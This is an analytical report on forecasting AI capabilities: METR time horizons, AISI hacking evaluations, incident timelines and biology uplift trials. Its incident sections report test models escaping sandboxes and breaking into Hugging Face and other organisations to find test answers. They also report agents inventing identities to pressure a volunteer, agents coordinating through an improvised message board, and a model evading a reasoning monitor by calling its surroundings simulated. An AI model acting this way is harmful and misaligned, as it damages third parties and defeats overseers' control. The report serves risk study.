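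Ho and colleagues then checked what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024 by drawing a straight line through the results so far. The line slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They had deliberately picked the least favorable date for the test, just before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier in the next year was a reasoning model.

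In the full record, progress appears to have sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. A forecast made then that assumed the old speed would have been 0.34 units too low a year later, or about six months of progress at the new speed. Ho and colleagues also estimated how their scale relates to METR's, and by that conversion this seemingly small error would put the task time horizon too low by a factor of about 3.5.

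In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But it also raised false alarms in 38 percent of simulations in which nothing had changed. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method caught all of them, only about 23 percent of its alarms would be genuine. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, which seems right.

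In the real data, progress sped up by a factor of 1.95. The method required a factor of two for an alarm, so an official who followed it strictly would have received none. Kwa and colleagues publicly raised the possibility of an acceleration about a year after it seems to have begun.

The acceleration may also be narrower than these totals suggest. Epoch AI found it on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Developers can train models by trial and error on such problems, and progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Hacking is also easy to check because an attack either works or doesn't, and AISI's doubling times for hacking tasks have been getting shorter. The trend could change again if AI speeds up its own development, a possibility METR examined in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at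 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Trend lines and judgment

For technology costs, simple trend models beat experts in the one direct comparison. For AI, the evidence slightly favors starting from a trend. Some survey respondents who underestimated progress on Cybench had ignored its past scores. Judgments that departed further from the trend were not accurate either. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt recalled reasonably compelling arguments that AI might have reached a task time horizon of eight hours by then, because developers were greatly expanding one kind of training. GPT-5 had recently reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR did not publish an estimate above eight hours until February 2026.

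Trend fitting still requires judgment, because someone has to choose the trend. In late November 2025, the best system had a task time horizon of about five hours. By the end of January 2026, METR had published growth rates of 3.4, 10 and 17 times a year. Extrapolating from five hours at those rates gives 17, 51 and 86 hours for late November 2026. The actual figure was around 40 hours. A forecaster had good reason to choose any of the three rates, because the first was based on the longest record, the second on recent models, and the third on recent models and the newest tasks.

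Cotra's first forecast combined the two approaches, and her adjustment was in the right direction. The sensible default for a government is probably to extend the recent trend, assume the forecast level a year out could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and revise the forecast every few months. If the level doubles every 3.6 months, an error of that size corresponds to about four to six months of lead time.

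A change of trend makes both approaches less accurate, because trend models extrapolate from past data and people mostly anchor on the same data. After the change in 2024, forecasts that relied on the longer record were too low, as COVID-19 forecasts were when a new wave began. Cases in an epidemic wave start to fall within weeks, but the faster AI trend has lasted more than two years, so a forecaster who noticed it late could still use it to make better forecasts.

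### Running out of hard tasks

A forecast has to start from a current measurement, and those measurements have become less reliable. METR (2026) acknowledged in February that most of its original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less. Only 19 of the software tasks used to estimate Claude Opus 4.6's horizon were longer than that, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, METR could say only that the horizon was probably between 5.3 and 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the latest doubling time, so METR's uncertainty about the current horizon was larger than the progress expected in the coming year.

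In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements of task time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. It did not publish an expanded task set until November. If the trend continued in between, the best systems' time horizons more than tripled while the best-known measure of them was saturated. METR also needs at least one to two weeks for a routine evaluation of a model, and it can't cover every release.

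Kinniment and colleagues report in the November update that measurement is getting harder. One likely reason is the time needed to record how long people take on each task. The original timings took 2,529 hours of work, which is enough for only about 63 attempts at tasks that last a working week. People succeeded in about half of their attempts in the longer of the original task sets, and at that rate the 63 attempts would produce around 32 usable timings.

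METR has also begun to test work that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, welcomed the change but said much more work is needed. These tasks leave room for evaluators to observe improvement, but they will need to repeat the measurements to establish a trend.

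Task length may also become a poor measure of AI capability for very long tasks. Cotra points out that a month-long software project is often a collection of shorter tasks that a team can share. AI systems that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much larger projects by dividing the work. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people who understand the whole project contribute a lot. But to the extent that it does, systems could pass a threshold of one month or one year soon after reaching 80 hours (two working weeks), and a forecast based on the doubling time would put that date far too late.

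### Test tasks and real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's results greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published figures on the tasks AI completes inside their own companies. Naam calculates that the task lengths implied by test scores, at an 80 percent success rate, are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

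Part of this gap is to be expected. Naam inferred the METR horizons from a general index of test scores, so they are not METR measurements. The human reference group could also account for much of the gap, because METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Kwa and colleagues had already found that AI does worse on messier tasks, such as those in a changing environment, but that its performance on them improved at a similar rate.

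If the gap stays at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, a given level of ability would arrive in ordinary work about 18 months after the test-based date. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. This is hard to judge from only a few months of data. If Naam is right, the delay before an ability becomes useful in messy work will keep growing.

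Whether a government should add 18 months to a test-based date depends on the task. The earlier, test-based date may be right for hacking, because finding a flaw in a program and checking whether an attack works is much like a test task. For a long research project with no clear measure of success, the test-based date could be too early.

### Gaps in the public record

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. Estimates of the computing power used in training exist for 43 of them and METR task time horizons for 26, but only seven have both. None of the closed systems from 2026 has an estimate of computing power, because their developers had disclosed too little. Seven systems are too few to estimate reliably how much extra warning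 governments would get from monitoring computing power, as Whittlestone and Clark proposed.

None of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample has a METR time horizon. This somewhat overstates the gap in METR's coverage, because METR lists measurements of DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking and several other open-weight models. Costa chose the sample for a particular analysis and does not present it as a complete list.

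The evidence also depends heavily on one organization, METR, whose version 1.1 program produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73 percent). These results share tasks, human timings and a method of analysis, so an error in any of these would affect all 52. By a standard measure of concentration, the whole record is equivalent to fewer than two independent sources of equal size.

Results from different versions of the same test also can't be compared directly. Seven systems have results on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's task set. Costa found that each doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95 percent interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Dividing the old doubling time of 109 days by 1.206 gives 90 days, close to METR's revised figure of 89. Joining the old results to the new ones without a correction would show an acceleration caused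 by the change of tasks.

Seven systems are also too few to measure the mismatch well. Costa calculates that they could reliably reveal only a difference of about 25 percent or more between versions, and that detecting a 10 percent difference would take about 31 systems. Evaluators can include more systems by rerunning old models on each new test, as long as those models are still available. OpenAI had already withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when Kwa and colleagues ran their tests, so the team used the closest substitutes.

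## AI hacking ability: when tests showed it and when incidents did

Hacking is the dangerous AI ability with the fullest record of both test results and real incidents. As with rofecoxib, subtracting the test dates from the incident dates gives the lead-time gain. Tests usually gave warning a few months before incidents did, although for attacks on well-secured networks the incident came first. The size of the gain depends on how much evidence an official would have wanted before believing the tests.

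### From beginner tasks to whole networks

The UK's AISI began testing hacking ability in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. It then moved to capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text. In the spring of 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model completed an expert-level one before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

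A capture-the-flag task tests one skill, but a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Both are easier than most real targets because the attacker starts inside the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

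AISI measures the trend by applying METR's task time horizon to its collection of short, self-contained hacking tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, it puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take.

Each model may use at most 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) per task, which limits how long it can keep trying. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap makes results comparable over time. Without it, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

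Because of the token cap, the results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, 40 times the cap here, and expects that models would do better with even more. Recent models benefit most from a larger budget, so the lower cap probably also makes progress look slower than it is. Tracking a steady trend therefore requires a different test from estimating the present danger.

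### What a faster doubling time did to the time remaining

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

Suppose a government has set a capability threshold at 16 times the November 2025 level. That is four doublings, which would take 32 months at the first rate and 19 months at the second. An official who started planning in November would have expected to have 29 months left in February, but under the revised rate only 16 remained. On the new estimate, progress had been faster since late 2024, so the official had never had the other 13 months.

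The new rate was also uncertain, because AISI fitted it to only a few models. Leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5 months, which would put the threshold 16 to 20 months from November. Other groups found a similar pace. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, with ten professional security experts. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, so the four doublings would take 39 or 23 months, depending on which years the forecaster used. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's results on software tasks.

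AISI made its February estimate internally. When it published the figure in the spring, it also reported that two new models had already outpaced that estimate.

### The jump of April 2026

The two models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73 percent of the time. It was also the first model to take over The Last Ones from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

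AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Evaluators who tested only at each product launch would have missed this improvement, because it came between two versions of the same model.

AISI could not say how far above its trend the new models were. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt with the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. The models failed so rarely that the upper end of each one's time horizon was very uncertain, as METR had found with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI also could not tell whether the jump was a single step or the start of a faster trend.

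Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly solved the saturation problem by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including some new and much harder ones, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. People who had thought the two models were equally good at hacking had often relied on nearly saturated benchmarks or on results from a weaker early version of Mythos Preview.

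In the example above, the threshold would have been 14 months away in April at the revised rate. A model seven months ahead of the trend would cut that to seven months, with a range of one to 11 months based on Epoch AI's interval. An official who believed in November that 32 months were left would therefore have had about seven left in April. This calculation mixes two different scales, so it only illustrates how quickly the remaining time can shrink.

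The index mostly measures how well models turn a known flaw into a working attack. Finding the flaw is a separate ability, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for it. It looked instead at how many serious flaws 21 organizations had recorded, which was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits to organizations searching their own software through Project Glasswing, so the rise might reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, whose maintainers had already used several other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better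 judging which flaws mattered.

Nobody could have predicted the date of the jump from the earlier trend. In June 2025, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks and found that the best models had a time horizon of six minutes at 50 percent success, doubling about every five months. A 20-hour attack like The Last Ones is 200 times as long, or 7.6 doublings away. Extending the trend would have put the first success at about August 2028, more than two years too late.

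Part of that error comes from the starting level of six minutes, which was probably too low because Peters gave models a single attempt at each task, while AISI let them use 100 million tokens on its network. A reader of the June 2025 post would still have been right about the direction and could have started preparing, and would have gone wrong only by relying on the date.

### Zero Energy: five months to build, solved at first use

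AISI responded to the jump by building harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

OpenAI's newest models took over the Zero Energy test network the first time AISI tested them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer." The conditions somewhat favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave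 the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

A test that one model always fails and the next always passes can show a large change but not how fast it happened. The time and cost of successful runs are more informative. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both versions had perfect success rates, but time and cost each fell by more than 60 percent, so evaluators could use them to keep tracking a trend after scores reach the maximum.

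AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, a few days before OpenAI launched it, and published the results on December 1, about two weeks after the launch. The results could have warned British officials before the model was available, but not the companies that might face attacks. Those companies did get another warning at launch, when OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for hacking ability. The NCSC gave them official advice in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which came out with AISI's results.

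### The incidents and their dates

An incident warns no one until somebody notices it, and it warns outsiders only once somebody publishes it. Each case therefore needs three dates.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. The company had noticed the campaign in mid-September while monitoring customers' use of its models. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US defense consultancy Booz Allen, describes it as the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure* notes that some security specialists were skeptical. An official might therefore reasonably have wanted more evidence.

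In the cases disclosed in the summer of 2026, nobody had told the AI systems to attack a real target. The most serious case began while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained access to 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

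Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, but it still did not know which model was responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The public learned that the models were OpenAI's on July 21, ten days after the intrusion began.

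That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. One model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the host removed it. Anthropic's staff had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. By then it had also scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

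AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorized actions that AI agents took on the live internet across 10 of 122 AISI test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Meta confirmed a similar break-in on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Deliberate attacks also continued, and Booz Allen cites reports that by mid-August suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country.

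| Incident | Happened | Noticed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | by September 2025 | September 2025 | November 2025 |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | September 9, 2026 |
| Three Claude models enter three organizations' systems | April 2026 onward | July 23–24, 2026 | July 30, 2026 |
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | July 11, 2026 onward | July 13–15 (Hugging Face), July 19–20 (OpenAI) | July 16 and 21, 2026 |
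| AI agents act against real people during an AISI test | July 25–28, 2026 | July 28, 2026 | August 4, 2026 |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 enters a company's systems | not disclosed | not disclosed | August 5, 2026 |

The delay between event and publication ranged from about a week to eight months. It was shortest where someone was monitoring the systems involved and longest where investigators had to search old records.

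### Lead-time gain under three tests of legibility

Two of these disclosures gave the public a new kind of warning. The one in November 2025 showed that AI could do most of the work in an attack directed by humans, and the one in July 2026 showed that it could break into a company without anyone directing it to. The table compares the dates of both disclosures with the dates when the test results became clear, by three standards of evidence.

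| Standard of evidence | Date met | Gain over the November 2025 disclosure | Gain over the July 2026 disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measured success on an expert-level task | about April 2025 | 7 months | 15 months |
| First published trend | June 2025 | 5 months | 13 months |
| Independent confirmation of the trend | December 2025 | −1 month | 7 months |

The earliest date applies only to AISI and the officials and companies it briefed. For everyone else, the first of these warnings was Peters's trend, which was one researcher's post with acknowledged weaknesses. AISI published its own trend in December 2025, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report used different tasks and also found rapid doubling, but its doubling time was eight months, much longer than Peters's five. Two groups' public estimates did not roughly agree until the spring of 2026, when figures of 4.7 and 5.7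 months were both available. That was well after the espionage disclosure and one to three months before Hugging Face's.

The gain also shrinks if the test has to resemble the incident, because an expert-level task is far simpler than taking over a network. AISI first saw a model take over a simulated company network in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face disclosure. It first published a model's success against a well-secured network in December, more than four months after that disclosure, so the lead-time gain is negative if the test must involve a well-secured network.

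The model that did most of the damage in the July intrusion into Hugging Face's network was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. A government that tested only products on sale, as Whittlestone and Clark proposed, could not have tested it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, played a smaller part in the intrusion. It later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a well-secured test network that is not equivalent to Hugging Face's. A model's failure against such a test network is therefore poor evidence that real companies are safe from it.

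A gain of about five months seems fair for the espionage campaign, if an official would have acted on one unconfirmed trend. For the Hugging Face intrusion, three to seven months is more defensible than the longer figures in the table. The gain is three months if the official needed to see a whole network compromised, and seven if a confirmed trend was enough.

Lead time to the break-ins was shorter. The earliest known case of a model entering outside systems without a human choosing the target dates from January 2026. Peters's trend preceded it by seven months and AISI's by one, but the first takeover of a simulated network came three months after it. In the three cases Anthropic described in July, the models needed only basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. Models could probably break into poorly defended companies some time before they could finish a 32-step attack, so anyone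 relying on a test based on that attack would have been warned too late.

### Incidents that only a developer could find

AI developers or evaluators discovered most of these incidents by checking their own records. Anthropic found the espionage campaign by monitoring its customers. It had contacted two of the three organizations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face was the exception, and it had an AI system monitoring its security logs.

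Publication dates are therefore a poor guide to when the incidents happened. Nobody outside the companies knew of any of the 2026 break-ins in the table until July 16. Over the next eight weeks, companies and AISI disclosed seven, the oldest from January. Much of this cluster appeared because people looked for break-ins after OpenAI's disclosure, so a chart by publication date would make the outbreak look more sudden than it was. Reports of heart attacks in patients taking rofecoxib similarly followed publicity.

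Developers can also monitor only the models they run themselves. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it could not tell whether the intruder was using a company's hosted model or an open-weight one. If the model was open-weight, no developer would have had logs to check. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, and evaluators can test them as well as they can test hosted models. The lead time gained from testing may therefore grow as attackers adopt open-weight models, because investigators will take longer to recognize attacks as the work of AI.

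Monitoring can fail even when a developer has complete records. When Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents, its newest live monitors reliably caught the behavior, but one that reviews a model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to report no real harm.

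Companies also choose how much to disclose. Meta would not give details of what its model had done, according to the US public radio station WUWM (2026). Databases that depend on news reports then add errors. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, has at least three entries for Meta's case. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records no damage, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records harm to property. *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combines the case with an unrelated court ruling. A government that tracked the growth in incidents by counting entries would count this one at least three times.

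### What the incidents revealed that tests had missed

Tests of hacking ability measure what a model can do when told to attack, whereas the 2026 incidents showed what some models do when they can't complete a task by permitted means. Anthropic found that its models pursued the task recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Its audits before release had not revealed how severe these faults were. Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real.

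It has since built one, an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The incidents therefore led evaluators to measure something new, though the models may behave differently outside a simulation.

Agents also cooperated when they were supposed to work alone. OpenAI found that its agents had improvised a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up work across separate test runs. According to OpenAI, this made them far more capable than any one of them would have been alone. During AISI's incident, an agent left public messages for others working on the same problem. A single agent's test score could therefore understate the danger from a group.

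Incidents can show whether success in a test carries over to real targets, which simulations leave open. AISI had warned that its test networks lacked active defenders, so it could not tell how models would perform against well-defended systems. In its first account of the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the abilities AISI had measured do apply in the real world. One intrusion is enough to show that models can succeed outside the laboratory, but not how often they would.

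OpenAI also had its own warnings before the intrusion. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July the security team rebuilt the affected system after an outage, still not understanding what the message board meant, and the tests resumed. Near misses like these could give earlier warning than published incidents, but only if the people who see them can reach someone with the authority to stop the work.

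Incidents can also interrupt the measurements. After its own incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests to improve security and could resume most of its testing only around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If the time horizon for hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months, it would have grown by more than a third during the two-month pause.

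## Biological misuse and AI-accelerated research: measurement without incidents

Officials can check tests of AI hacking ability against real break-ins. They have no such record for biological weapons, and a single successful attack could kill too many people for any government to wait for one as evidence. When AI speeds up AI research, there may be no incident at all, only stronger models that arrive sooner than anyone had planned for. In both cases, officials have to base their decisions on measurement alone.

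The absence of incidents is also weak evidence that the risk is low. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median answer was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97 percent at the lower rate and still 86 percent at the higher one. Anyone who waited for an epidemic before concluding that the risk had risen could therefore miss a fivefold increase for a decade.

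### What tests and trials measure in biology

The easiest way to measure a model's biological ability is to ask it questions, for example about laboratory methods or why an experiment failed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models outperform experts on several such tests. But the questions cover facts and short tasks in a controlled digital setting, so a high score doesn't show that a beginner could get the right advice from the model and carry it out by hand.

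Trials of novices come closer to this by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than without it. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Two trials published in February 2026 had very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, all done on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than them on three.

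In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues had 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no protocols or help from other people. Those in the AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

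Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group would have needed about 13 completions, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate, for the difference to be statistically significant.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. The gap was widest for growing cells, where 69 percent of people succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were reached by a larger share of the AI group. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did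 this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered comparison.

### How far test scores overstate the danger

The top of the laboratory range, 2.62, is just below the bottom of the computer-task range, 2.63. The two trials measured different things, and the obvious explanation for the gap is that laboratory work demands more than correct answers. The AI group got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analyzing genetic sequences and choosing materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more.

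This is good evidence that a knowledge test, taken alone, overstates what a novice could do with a model in mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about a determined group with some training and more than eight weeks, and we can infer little from it about later models. Zhang found that AI working alone often scored higher than novices using it, so the novices left much of its ability unused. More practice, or models that need less skillful prompting, could narrow that gap without any advance in biological knowledge.

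Laboratory trials are slow, too. Hong and colleagues published their results nearly eight months after the first session. AI's task time horizon for software has recently doubled about every 110 days. If its biological abilities improved at that rate, they would have more than quadrupled before the results came out. Nobody has shown that they improve that fast, but by the time any trial of this kind is published, users have already replaced the models it tested.

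A government therefore gets a warning that is probably too early from test scores and a late one from laboratory trials. The most useful thing it could do is repeat the same trial with each generation of models, because a single trial can show that the danger lags behind the scores but not whether the lag is shrinking.

### Safeguards without proof

Developers did not wait for such trials before tightening safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models, including filters for dangerous biological requests and better protection against theft of the model. The company had not established that the model had crossed its capability threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. It acted because, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out.

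OpenAI took a similar step in July, when it began treating its ChatGPT agent as "high" risk in biology, also as a precaution. In the survey described earlier, the median forecaster gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high by the end of 2025. Epoch AI explains that, under the rules in force when the survey began, the higher rating could be justified if a model could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give meaningful help to anyone with basic training. Many forecasters argued, probably correctly, that the first was hard, but they did not expect the second.

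The survey also asked about three other OpenAI ratings. Forecasters gave a 60 percent chance that the rating for hacking would rise from low to medium and a 65 percent chance of the same for model autonomy, and both rose. Someone who had answered 50 percent to all three settled questions would have had a slightly lower average squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. The fourth rating, for persuasion, never produced a result because OpenAI dropped the category, a risk for any forecasting record that depends on a developer's own ratings.

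According to Epoch AI, the biology forecast fits a wider pattern in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, most experts thought AI would match top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but later testing found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already did.

The experts' date was wrong by at least five years, but it was for a test score. In a trial that Hong and colleagues ran a few months later, AI did not clearly make novices competent in the laboratory. An official who had planned on the experts' date would have lost nearly all the expected lead time before the test result, but perhaps much less of the lead time before the danger.

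The trial can't settle whether Anthropic's decision was a false alarm, because its results are consistent with anything from AI being a hindrance to AI making success more than twice as likely. Waiting for the result would have delayed the safeguards by nine months without settling the question. Acting when a danger can no longer be ruled out seems right for filters, because a company can loosen them later and they affect only a small share of its customers. The same standard would be much harder to defend for a measure that stopped a whole field of research.

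### Anthropic's speed-up

AI-accelerated research is AI development in which AI does part of the work. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Tests of finished models measure this acceleration only indirectly, so the best evidence comes from inside AI companies.

METR examined Anthropic unusually closely in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR, which took no payment, estimated in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would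 not be surprising.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the index that Ho and colleagues built by combining many tests. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

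The uncertainty matters for planning. Suppose a capability threshold was 24 months away in October 2025 at the old speed. AI would reach it in about 18 months at 1.3 times that speed, and in eight months at three times the speed. At 1.9 times, it would take just under 13 months, until about November 2026, the month METR published. An official who had not heard of the change would then have believed the threshold was still 11 months away.

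METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was much less sure of this split than of the acceleration, and thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out what a doubling of the pace of progress would imply for researchers, though Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each supplied half of the old progress, and computing power kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms supplied two thirds, the figure would be two and a half. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

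Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, computing power matters as much as labor, so the rate at which researchers find improvements rises with the square root of their labor. Doubling or tripling that rate then takes four to nine times the labor. Because researchers use up the easiest ideas first, she puts the current figure at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

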